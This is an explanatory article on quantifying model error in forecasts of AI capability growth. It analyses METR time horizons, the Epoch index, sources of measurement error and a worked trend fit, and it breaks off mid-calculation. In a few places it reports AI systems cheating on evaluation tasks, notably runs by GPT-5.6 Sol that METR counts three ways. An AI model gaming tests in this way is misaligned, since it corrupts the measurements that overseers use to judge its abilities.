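# Quantifying model error in projections of AI capability growth

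## What is being projected, and what counts as model error

A projection of AI capability fits a statistical or mathematical model to measurements of past AI systems' performance and extrapolates it to a future date. Here, "model" always refers to the mathematics, and "AI systems" refers to the language models and agents being tested. Model error is the difference between the value the model predicts for a date and the value later measured.

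Governments and companies plan around projections of AI capability growth. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that influential projections deserve the same adversarial scrutiny as climate and macroeconomic models, including systematic comparison with outcomes. To scrutinise a projection this way, a reviewer has to know what quantity the model projects and which of several causes could make it wrong.

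### Two measures of capability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes estimates of their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task. People and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR reads the horizon from a curve that relates the AI system's success rate to human completion time.

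A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert about two hours. People misread it as the time the AI system works alone, but the system usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

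The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

C_m is the capability of AI system m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker systems from stronger ones. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If a system's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. With α_b at 1, it should score 73% if its capability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Ho and colleagues estimated every C_m, D_b and α_b together from 1,324 scores of 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks.

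The data do not determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of about 2.65. Epoch's published index uses a different scaling and puts GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with C, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). On their fitted line, one unit of C corresponds to 5.3 doublings of the time horizon.

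### Why capability has no good y-axis

Claims about "faster progress" or "a bigger jump" need a scale on which equal differences represent equal changes, just as one more degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature on a cold day or a hot one. There is no good reason to think either capability measure has this property. Someone can accept that a longer time horizon means a more capable AI system and still deny that the size of the difference between two horizons means anything.

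METR's published time horizons are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. Hardly anyone believes that this single step added more capability than all progress from the first computers up to Opus 4.5, as it would have if minutes measured capability. On a logarithmic scale the step is 1.3 doublings, which sounds more sensible, but that impression depends on the choice of scale. The exponential trend may also come partly from people, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to that person's ability. If so, steady improvement in an AI system would show up as exponential growth in its time horizon.

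The Epoch index has a similar problem. It spaces AI systems using a logistic curve, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 50% to 73% on every benchmark. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the systems differently. Benchmark designers also design their tests to measure whatever separates the leading systems at the time. Both measures show a speed-up in 2024, but both rely on longer, multi-step tasks for the newer systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems.

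Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside that range the relation is close to linear, which is somewhat reassuring for projections from recent, longer horizons.

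These problems weaken claims that capability itself is exploding or levelling off, but they matter less for forecasts of a specific measurement. For example, we can check whether a specified task suite shows a 50% horizon above 100 hours by a given date, and measure how many doublings a model's forecast was off by. Changing the chart's axis doesn't affect this error because the predicted and observed horizons stay the same.

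### How fast the readings are rising

METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January and estimated that the time horizon of AI systems since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older suite. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human completion times when estimating the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not cover the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

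In METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations that AI systems designed to be useful. The quoted growth rates mostly describe work that a computer can check.

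On the Epoch measure, Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They converted this to a time horizon that doubles about every four months. When they fitted a line with one bend, the bend came in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after.

Those data end in 2025, and progress appears to have sped up since, at least at one company. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats: the true factor could lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3, the index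 favours easily checked tasks, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR thought most useful. The estimate also draws on AI systems that Anthropic has not released. It gives forecasters reason to doubt the 2025 slope, but they can't use it as a new slope for the whole industry.

### Trend, input and feedback models

The simplest projection model is a linear trend in which capability rises by a fixed amount each year from some starting level. The model doesn't include the causes of the rise. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line three years ahead, to a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, and called the forecast naive.

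An input-driven model ties capability to its causes. Ho and colleagues also wrote

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the computation used to train an AI system, k the return on more of it, and b the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 and the yearly rise in b at about 0.30, both with wide uncertainty. Suppose that training computation quadruples every year. Capability then rises by 0.168 × ln 4 + 0.30, or 0.53 units a year. If computation only doubles each year, the figure drops to 0.41. The model can answer "what if the spending slows?", which a bare trend cannot, but somebody has to supply the future path of F.

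In a feedback model, capability also speeds up its own growth, because AI systems help to do AI research. A minimal version is

dC/dt = g × (1 + f × (C − C₀))

with g the present growth rate, C₀ the present capability and f the strength of the feedback. Take g as 0.55 and, purely for illustration, f as 0.5. After one year the feedback model gives a gain of 0.63 units where the plain trend gives 0.55, a difference that measurement could easily hide. After three years the gains are 2.56 and 1.65. On the conversion of Ho and colleagues, that gap is almost five doublings, a factor of about 29 in time horizon. METR's work at Anthropic bears on f: according to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration there to the use of AI, while stressing how uncertain the share is. That is evidence that f is above zero, though it does not fix its value for the industry.

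### The vocabulary of system identification

System identification is the engineering discipline of building models of changing systems from data. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, break the work into data, a set of candidate models, a criterion of fit, and validation. The data record what went into the system and what came out. The candidate models are the forms the engineer will consider, say all straight lines. The engineer uses the criterion, often the sum of squared differences between measured and modelled output, to choose one model from that set. Validation tests whether the chosen model is good enough for its purpose, preferably on data not used in the fit. If the model fails, the engineer goes back and changes the data or the candidates.

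Each part has a counterpart in AI forecasting. The inputs are compute and research effort, the outputs are benchmark results, and the candidate models are trends, input-driven models or feedback models. The data are more limited, because the history of AI cannot be rerun, whereas an engineer can usually shake an aircraft wing again, harder and at other frequencies. Schoukens and Ljung strongly warn users of nonlinear models against extrapolating unless physical insight supplies the shape of the curve outside the data. A forecast of AI capability in 2029 is an extrapolation by definition, and no such physical insight supports it.

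### Splitting the error

Measurement error is the difference between a measured capability value and the value the measurement was meant to give. When METR changed task suites, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, or 0.63 doublings, although GPT-5 itself was the same AI system. Process noise changes the system and carries forward. If a laboratory happens on a better training method a year early, every later AI system can inherit the gain, while a faulty test spoils only the readings that use it. Schoukens and Ljung keep the two apart with a pair of equations. In slightly simplified notation, the first carries the system from one period to the next:

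s_next = p( s, u, w )

The second turns the present state into a reading:

y = q( s, u ) + v

Here s is the internal state of the system, u the known inputs, and y the measured output; p and q are functions. Process noise w enters the state and so affects later states and outputs, whereas measurement noise v affects only the measurement at that time.

The remaining errors are in the forecaster's model. Parameter error is error in the fitted numbers, such as the slope of a trend, and comes from few or noisy data points. Structural error occurs when the model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved trend, and would remain even with unlimited perfect data. Input error comes from a wrong assumption about the future values of the model's inputs, such as compute spending.

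For a model that computes its output from inputs alone, with additive disturbances that do not depend on those inputs, Schoukens and Ljung split the total error as follows:

y − h(u, θ̂) = ν + [ h₀(u) − h(u, θ*) ] + [ h(u, θ*) − h(u, θ̂) ]

The left side is the measured value minus the fitted model's value, where θ̂ stands for the parameters estimated from the data. The term ν, called the innovation, is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted even if they knew the true system h₀. The first bracket is the structural error, the distance between the true system and θ*, the best version of the chosen model that unlimited data would yield. The second bracket is the random error, the distance between that best version and the fitted one. More data shrinks the random error but not the structural error.

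Which version is "best" depends on the inputs in the record. Schoukens and Ljung fit a straight line to an arctangent, a curve that is steep in the middle and flattens towards the ends. The fitted line is steep when the inputs are bunched near the middle and shallower when most of them are at the extremes. Similarly, a trend fitted to AI systems from 2019 to 2025 is the best line for those years but may not be the best for later years.

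Their formula applies when the inputs are known. A forecaster has to guess the future inputs, and using the guess û in place of the true inputs u adds an input error of h(u, θ̂) − h(û, θ̂).

Ho and colleagues found that a linear extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated AI capabilities over the following year, probably because developers adopted reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who considers such inventions rare shocks would classify the error as process noise, while one who expects them every few years would classify it as structural error in any model that omits them. Nobody knows h₀, so the historical record can't show which forecaster is right.

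### One step ahead, or three years

A one-step prediction uses every measurement up to now to estimate the next one. A simulation uses only the inputs and the model's own past outputs. Schoukens and Ljung show the difference with a model that omits a small constant c from each step. The one-step prediction is always wrong by c, because each prediction starts from a new measurement. The simulation's error grows by c at each step, reaching ct after t steps.

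If a model misses a tenth of a doubling each quarter, its forecast for the next quarter is off by about 7%, an error that the scatter between AI systems would easily hide. After three years without correction, the forecast is off by 1.2 doublings, a factor of 2.3.

Long-range AI projection resembles simulation, since no measurement from 2028 is available to correct a forecast for 2029. It is harder than the textbook case, in which the engineer knows the inputs. A model that someone refits after every major release can have a good record of forecasting the next release and still be badly wrong three years out. Schoukens and Ljung saw the same gap on an electronic circuit, where linear models gave usable one-step predictions but much poorer simulations. Noise was well below 1% of the signal, so nearly all the error was structural.

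### Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and bounds

A confidence interval for a parameter shows how precisely the data determine one number in the model. Ho and colleagues' interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the slope is an example. Over three years, lines with those two slopes diverge by 0.66 units, which is 3.5 doublings of time horizon, or a factor of about 11. This range covers only uncertainty about the position of the trend line.

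A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future measurement with a stated probability. It accounts for both uncertainty in the trend line and the scatter of individual AI systems around it, including measurement error, so it is wider than the confidence interval for the line at the same date. Readers who mistake a confidence band around a trend for the range of likely outcomes will see results fall outside it more often than they expect.

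Both intervals normally assume that the model has the right form. When it does not, the usual formulas can make the intervals far too narrow. In a wind-tunnel test that Schoukens and Ljung describe, the standard calculation understated the variation across repeated experiments by a factor of about three. They advise repeating the experiment with different inputs and observing the spread, but AI forecasters cannot do this.

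A guaranteed bound instead relies on hard limits that the forecaster assumes, for example that no reading is off by more than one doubling and that the yearly growth rate never changes by more than a set amount. All the models that respect those limits and fit the record form the unfalsified set, and the bound runs from the lowest value any of them gives to the highest. It doesn't assign probabilities within that range. The outcome is guaranteed to fall within the bound only if the limits hold. No physical law sets these limits for AI capability, so the forecaster has to choose and defend them.

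## The error in each measured data point

METR estimates each time horizon with a statistical fit, so each point on its chart has error even before anyone draws a trend line. The interval METR publishes with each point covers random variation in which tasks are in the suite and how the attempts went. It doesn't cover errors in the human times or in the shape of the fitted curve. These errors are largest for the newest AI systems.

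### How METR makes one point

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's enlarged task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, was released in January 2026 and has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. The other 66 are very short tasks that METR calls SWAA. The tasks belong to about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks.

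METR assigns each task a human completion time. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on the task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If nobody attempts the task or every attempt fails, a researcher estimates the time. Drew Nguyen and Fithian count such estimates for 29% of the tasks.

The AI system attempts each task about six to eight times. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers re-score runs in which the system appears to have cheated. METR then fits a curve for the chance of success:

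p = σ( β × (ln h − ln t) )

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic curve, and h and β are the two numbers to be fitted. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the same equation for p = 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, which gives the model an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

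METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Tasks in the same family resemble each other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then has a total weight of 4, where equal weights would give it 16.

The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates how the result would vary if METR had used other tasks. METR draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as in the original set. It draws tasks within each chosen family, and attempts within each chosen task, in the same way. It then recomputes the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon, and repeats the whole process many times. The published interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

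These intervals are wide. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The lower bound is 1.4 doublings below the estimate, and the upper bound is 2.1 doublings above it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper side is longer because few tasks are long enough to show where the system starts to fail.

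Comparisons between AI systems are somewhat more precise than the individual measurements. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, the measured horizons of all strong systems will be too long, and part of this error cancels when one horizon is divided by another. Even so, METR sees little point in caring whether a new system's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

A bootstrap redraws only tasks already in the suite, so it estimates how much the result depends on the particular software tasks METR wrote, but not how it would differ for other kinds of work. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, a difference of five to seven doublings.

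### Errors outside the published interval

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR changed one part of its analysis at a time and measured how much the results shifted. The shifts below are for recent AI systems and have been converted from percentages to doublings.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | ±1.0 |
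| Shape of the success curve | Alternatives up to 35% lower | Up to −0.6 |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | −0.7 for Opus 4.6 |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, plausibly 0–60% | −0.5 (0 to −1.3) |
| Regularisation mistake, since corrected | Up to 20% lower after correction | Up to −0.3 |

The published interval includes only the first of these. For the other four, reasonable alternatives tend to lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, though METR finds that the lower values generally stay within the published intervals. Two more changes, dropping the family weights and dropping the SWAA tasks, each moved the results by less than 10%.

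The regularisation mistake is a small example of how an analysis choice can tilt a trend. Until 3 March 2026 the fitting program also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong AI system passes most tasks in the suite, so the data mainly determine the top of its curve. A shallower curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length, which made the system's horizon too long. For weak systems the data mostly determine the bottom of the curve, so their horizons came out too short.

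### The shape of the success curve

The logistic curve predicts a success probability close to 100% on easy tasks. AI systems sometimes fail these tasks, and these failures strongly affect the fit. A failure on a task with a predicted success probability of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a task at 90%. The fitting program can reduce this penalty only by making the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

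In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this performance is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The drop is a problem for anyone who reads the 50% horizon as a summary of overall ability.

METR also tried about ten other ways to fit the curve. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for some failure on easy tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimised squared error, or estimated the curve's shape from the data. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other systems varied less, because their horizons are further from the longest tasks in the suite.

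To compare the methods, METR hid one task family at a time, refitted the curve without it, and predicted the results on the hidden family. Hiding single tasks would have made the test too easy, because a near-copy of the hidden task would often remain in the data. A logistic curve with one slope β shared by all AI systems predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each system apparently adds more noise than information. With the shared slope, METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, half a doubling below the headline value.

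### Public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. Removing the public tasks hardly changes the measured horizon of most AI systems, but METR found that it lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that fall comes from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task, and from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a program or a training run, so the scores are probably genuine. Even so, a handful of tasks moved the headline figure by 0.7 doublings.

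Using only private tasks would avoid the suspicion but leave too little data. In a discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's researchers calculates that cutting the original suite from 170 tasks to the 32 fully private HCAST ones would make the error bars √(170/32), or about 2.3, times as wide, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

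### Noise in the human times

The horizontal axis of the success curve is human time, which is known only roughly. By comparing people who completed the same task, METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is 4. Averaging reduces the error. Under METR's noise model, 80% of averages of four successful attempts fall within a factor of about 1.6.

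Some of the error is systematic. People could give up on a task, and most attempts had an eight-hour limit. Since METR averages only the successful times, the recorded time for a hard task is probably too short. METR agrees that counting the failures would raise its time estimates, but left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Arithmetic means would also be about 25% higher than the geometric means METR uses.

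The estimates may also be too high. One HCAST contributor wrote a task that nobody completed under METR's timing, so the estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they were honest, but is uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also list the easy version of this task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

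When the contributor left out every task whose length was estimated, the trend barely changed. At the time, the best time horizons were under an hour, and AI systems rarely solved these tasks, most of which were hard. An error in a task's length hardly affects the fit if the system fails the task anyway. Time horizons have since reached the lengths of those tasks, so the result now offers little reassurance.

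Random noise in the recorded times also causes bias. The tasks with the longest recorded times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam tend to have been lucky. An AI system that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed, which raises its 50% horizon. Noise lowers the 80% horizon, because failing a hard task whose recorded time is too short counts as failing an easy one.

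### Estimating the effect with SIMEX

Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but anyone can add more and see what happens. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", uses this to estimate what the result would be without noise. METR applied it as follows:

1. Estimate how noisy the human times already are. METR used a standard deviation of 0.78 on the natural-log scale for one timed attempt, dividing the variance by the number of attempts, and 1.05 for a researcher's estimate.
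2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ. At λ = 1, the added variance equals the variance already there.
3. Multiply the task lengths by random noise of that size to make 200 altered data sets, and compute the time horizon for each.
4. Repeat for other values of λ and fit the curve H(λ) = H(0) × exp(bλ), where H(0) is the time horizon from the real data.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing all the original noise. The corrected horizon is H(0) × exp(−b).

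The correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies that b is about 0.45, so on the fitted curve, adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon by 57%.

The last step is the weak one because all the simulated data have more noise than the real data, while the curve is used to estimate the result for data with less noise, where there is nothing to check it against. A different formula could fit the simulations about as well and give a different value at −1. The result also depends on the assumed size and form of the noise. Individual simulations vary a lot, and the same amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR says it cannot rule out a true reduction anywhere from nothing to 60%.

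The correction is more believable because it brings the curves closer together. The shared-slope curve originally gave Opus 4.6 a much shorter horizon than the standard curve did. With the correction, the two give 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes, and two of the other curves give about 7 hours. The noisy times therefore probably caused some of the disagreement between curves. Restricting the corrected analysis to private tasks lowers the standard estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, which is 1.2 doublings below the headline figure and close to the bottom of the published interval.

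As a cruder check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight. Recent 50% horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so large overestimates of the longest tasks' times can't explain the high values by themselves.

### Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty

Repeated runs show that a task's difficulty depends on more than how long it takes a human, which is the only factor METR's curve accounts for. If each run succeeded independently at the fitted rate, about 60% of the sets of runs on a task would be all passes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. An AI system can usually either do a particular task or not, so eight runs on one task provide much less information than one run on each of eight different tasks.

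Nguyen and Fithian gave every task its own difficulty, made up of a part that depends on human time, a part shared by its family, and a part specific to the task. They also let human time affect difficulty through a flexible curve. In the simpler of their two models, which leaves out the separate difficulties, the equation is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the AI system's ability and f is a spline, a smooth curve joined from short pieces. All 26 AI systems share the same f. METR had tried splines before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each system.

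They split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the models to four, and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. They scored the predictions on four measures, including the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result), and weighted the tasks in three ways, for 12 comparisons in total. Both of their models had better point estimates than METR's shared-slope curve in all 12.

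Most of the improvement is for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those systems' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals, which were too narrow because METR assumed a straight line. For the strongest systems, the competing curves nearly coincide, so the work gives little reason to doubt METR's recent values but does not make them more precise.

A system's time horizon is the task length whose difficulty matches the system's ability. Because f is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not always take the same gain in ability. Tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are almost equally hard, so a small improvement moves the horizon from one to the other, whereas the same multiple takes a much larger improvement where f is steep. A flat stretch also magnifies errors in ability. If f rises a fifth as fast as elsewhere, a given error in ability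 produces five times as many doublings of error in the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability estimates, after stretching and shifting the scale to match METR's chart. These rescaled abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. METR's straight-line model may therefore be a good measure of ability on these tasks, labelled in minutes. This would support using the trend as a record of progress, but it would make a ten-minute horizon a less reliable guide to which tasks a system can do. Nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours, where the suite has no tasks.

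### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

If tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, "succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. The typical 80% horizon is the task length at which the system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random. Someone deciding whether to give the system a task usually needs the marginal horizon, since they don't know how hard the task will be.

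The marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one. Suppose one-hour tasks are split equally among average ones, ones two units easier on the logistic scale, and ones two units harder. A system with an 80% chance of success on the average tasks has a 97% chance on the easy ones and a 35% chance on the hard ones, for a mean of 71%. The easy tasks raise the mean less than the hard ones lower it because success can't exceed 100%. With β at 1, the typical 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the marginal one is about an eighth. At 50%, the two definitions agree if difficulties spread evenly in both directions.

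The real spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length seems to be large. On one estimate, a task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. With that spread, the typical 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is about 110 minutes and the marginal one is about 5 minutes, compared with METR's published value of 42 minutes.

METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, including the hard ones, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. The published value is therefore closer to a marginal horizon than a typical one, so it is not evidence that METR overstates reliability, although a two-parameter curve can only approximate a marginal horizon. The 4.7 is also probably too high, because it counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. A fit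 that treats timed and estimated tasks separately gives recent systems marginal 80% horizons about twice METR's. Estimates of the 80% horizon thus range from far below the published value to double it, so it deserves less trust than the 50% horizon.

METR also derives its 80% horizon from the fitted curve instead of measuring it separately. METR notes that because h and β determine the whole curve, doing better on very long tasks can lower a system's 80% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost none faulty. If 2% of tasks were broken, every system would have a 99% horizon of zero.

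### When AI systems reach the end of the suite

The suite can measure an AI system's time horizon well only if it contains some tasks that the system usually passes and some that it usually fails. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 has a 37% chance of success at 30 hours, and the suite has no tasks longer than that. Its chance would fall to 10% only at about 470 hours, so most of the lower half of the curve is extrapolated from the upper half. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact.

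On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. The value for Mythos Preview is best read as "at least 16 hours", which statisticians call a censored measurement. Entering it as exactly 16 hours pulls the end of the trend down, and dropping such values removes the strongest systems from the data. It is better to score a trend on this data point by the probability it assigns to values above 16 hours.

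GPT-5.6 Sol has three published values, depending on whether METR counts the runs in which it cheated as passes, counts them as failures, or excludes them. Counting a run as a pass assumes that the system could have done the task honestly, counting it as a failure assumes that it could not, and excluding it leaves fewer results on the tasks where cheating was common. Bootstrapping over tasks cannot determine which choice is right, so anyone fitting a trend to recent data should fit it separately with each of the three values.

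The much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update should eventually replace some lower bounds with estimates. Before the new horizons can extend the old series, someone has to test older AI systems on the new tasks, because changing the task suite changes the measured horizon of the same system, as it did for GPT-5.

Timing people on longer tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks with two human attempts each, which would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR will therefore probably rely more on estimated times, which are noisier than measured ones.

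### What these errors do to a trend

A trend in time horizons is a line through their logarithms, so the effect of measurement error depends on how the error, counted in doublings, varies along the line. Independent errors scatter the points and widen the interval around the slope. An error that all points share shifts the whole line without changing its slope or the scatter around it, so it can't be detected from the scatter. For example, if METR's contractors take twice as long as a developer's own engineers would, every time horizon is one doubling too high. The doubling time stays the same, but a forecast of when AI systems will reach a given horizon is too early by one doubling time, or 131 days on METR's trend since 2023.

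An error that grows with capability changes the slope. METR found that noise in the human times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, but the correction for Opus 4.6 is about 0.65 doublings. As a rough illustration, a doubling time of 131 days gives 5.6 doublings in two years. If an overstatement grew evenly from zero to 0.65 doublings over that period, removing it would leave 4.9 doublings and a doubling time of 148 days. Curve shape and public tasks also affect the estimate for Opus 4.6 more than those for most systems, and developers who train towards a published measure could add another error that grows over time.

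Errors in task length have a limited effect on the long-run trend because the tasks cover a wide range, which METR puts at a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the error grows steadily with task length until the longest tasks are recorded at twice their true length, the slope over the full range is only about 8% too steep. The same errors can distort claims about a recent speed-up more, since those claims compare a few late points with the earlier line. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, points out that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline. If METR systematically misjudged their lengths, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

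## Fitting a trend and computing its interval

The standard projection is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons. A forecaster can calculate the line and its interval by hand from a few data points. The example below uses the time horizons of five AI systems released in 2025, taken from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January release of the enlarged task suite. METR's fits use more systems, but five are enough to show every step.

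### The line through five systems

Let x be the number of days since 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of the 50% horizon in minutes, so that the horizon doubles each time y increases by 1.

| AI system | Release date | x | Horizon (min) | y | Line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 | 6.13 | −0.23 |
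| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 51 | 121 | 6.92 | 6.57 | +0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 | 101 | 6.66 | 6.87 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 164 | 214 | 7.74 | 7.53 | +0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 273 | 320 | 8.32 | 8.45 | −0.13 |

The method of least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Its slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 385.7 / 45,470 = 0.00848 doublings a day

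where x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 115 days and 7.109. The line passes through the point of averages, so its equation is

y = 7.109 + 0.00848 × (x − 115)

The doubling time is 1/0.00848, or 118 days.

The squared residuals add up to 0.2845. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives the residual standard deviation s, 0.308 doublings, so a typical system lies above or below the line by a factor of about 1.24. The divisor is three because the fit uses five points to estimate two numbers, the line's height and its slope, which leaves three degrees of freedom for measuring the scatter.

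The standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)² = 0.308 / 213.2 = 0.00144

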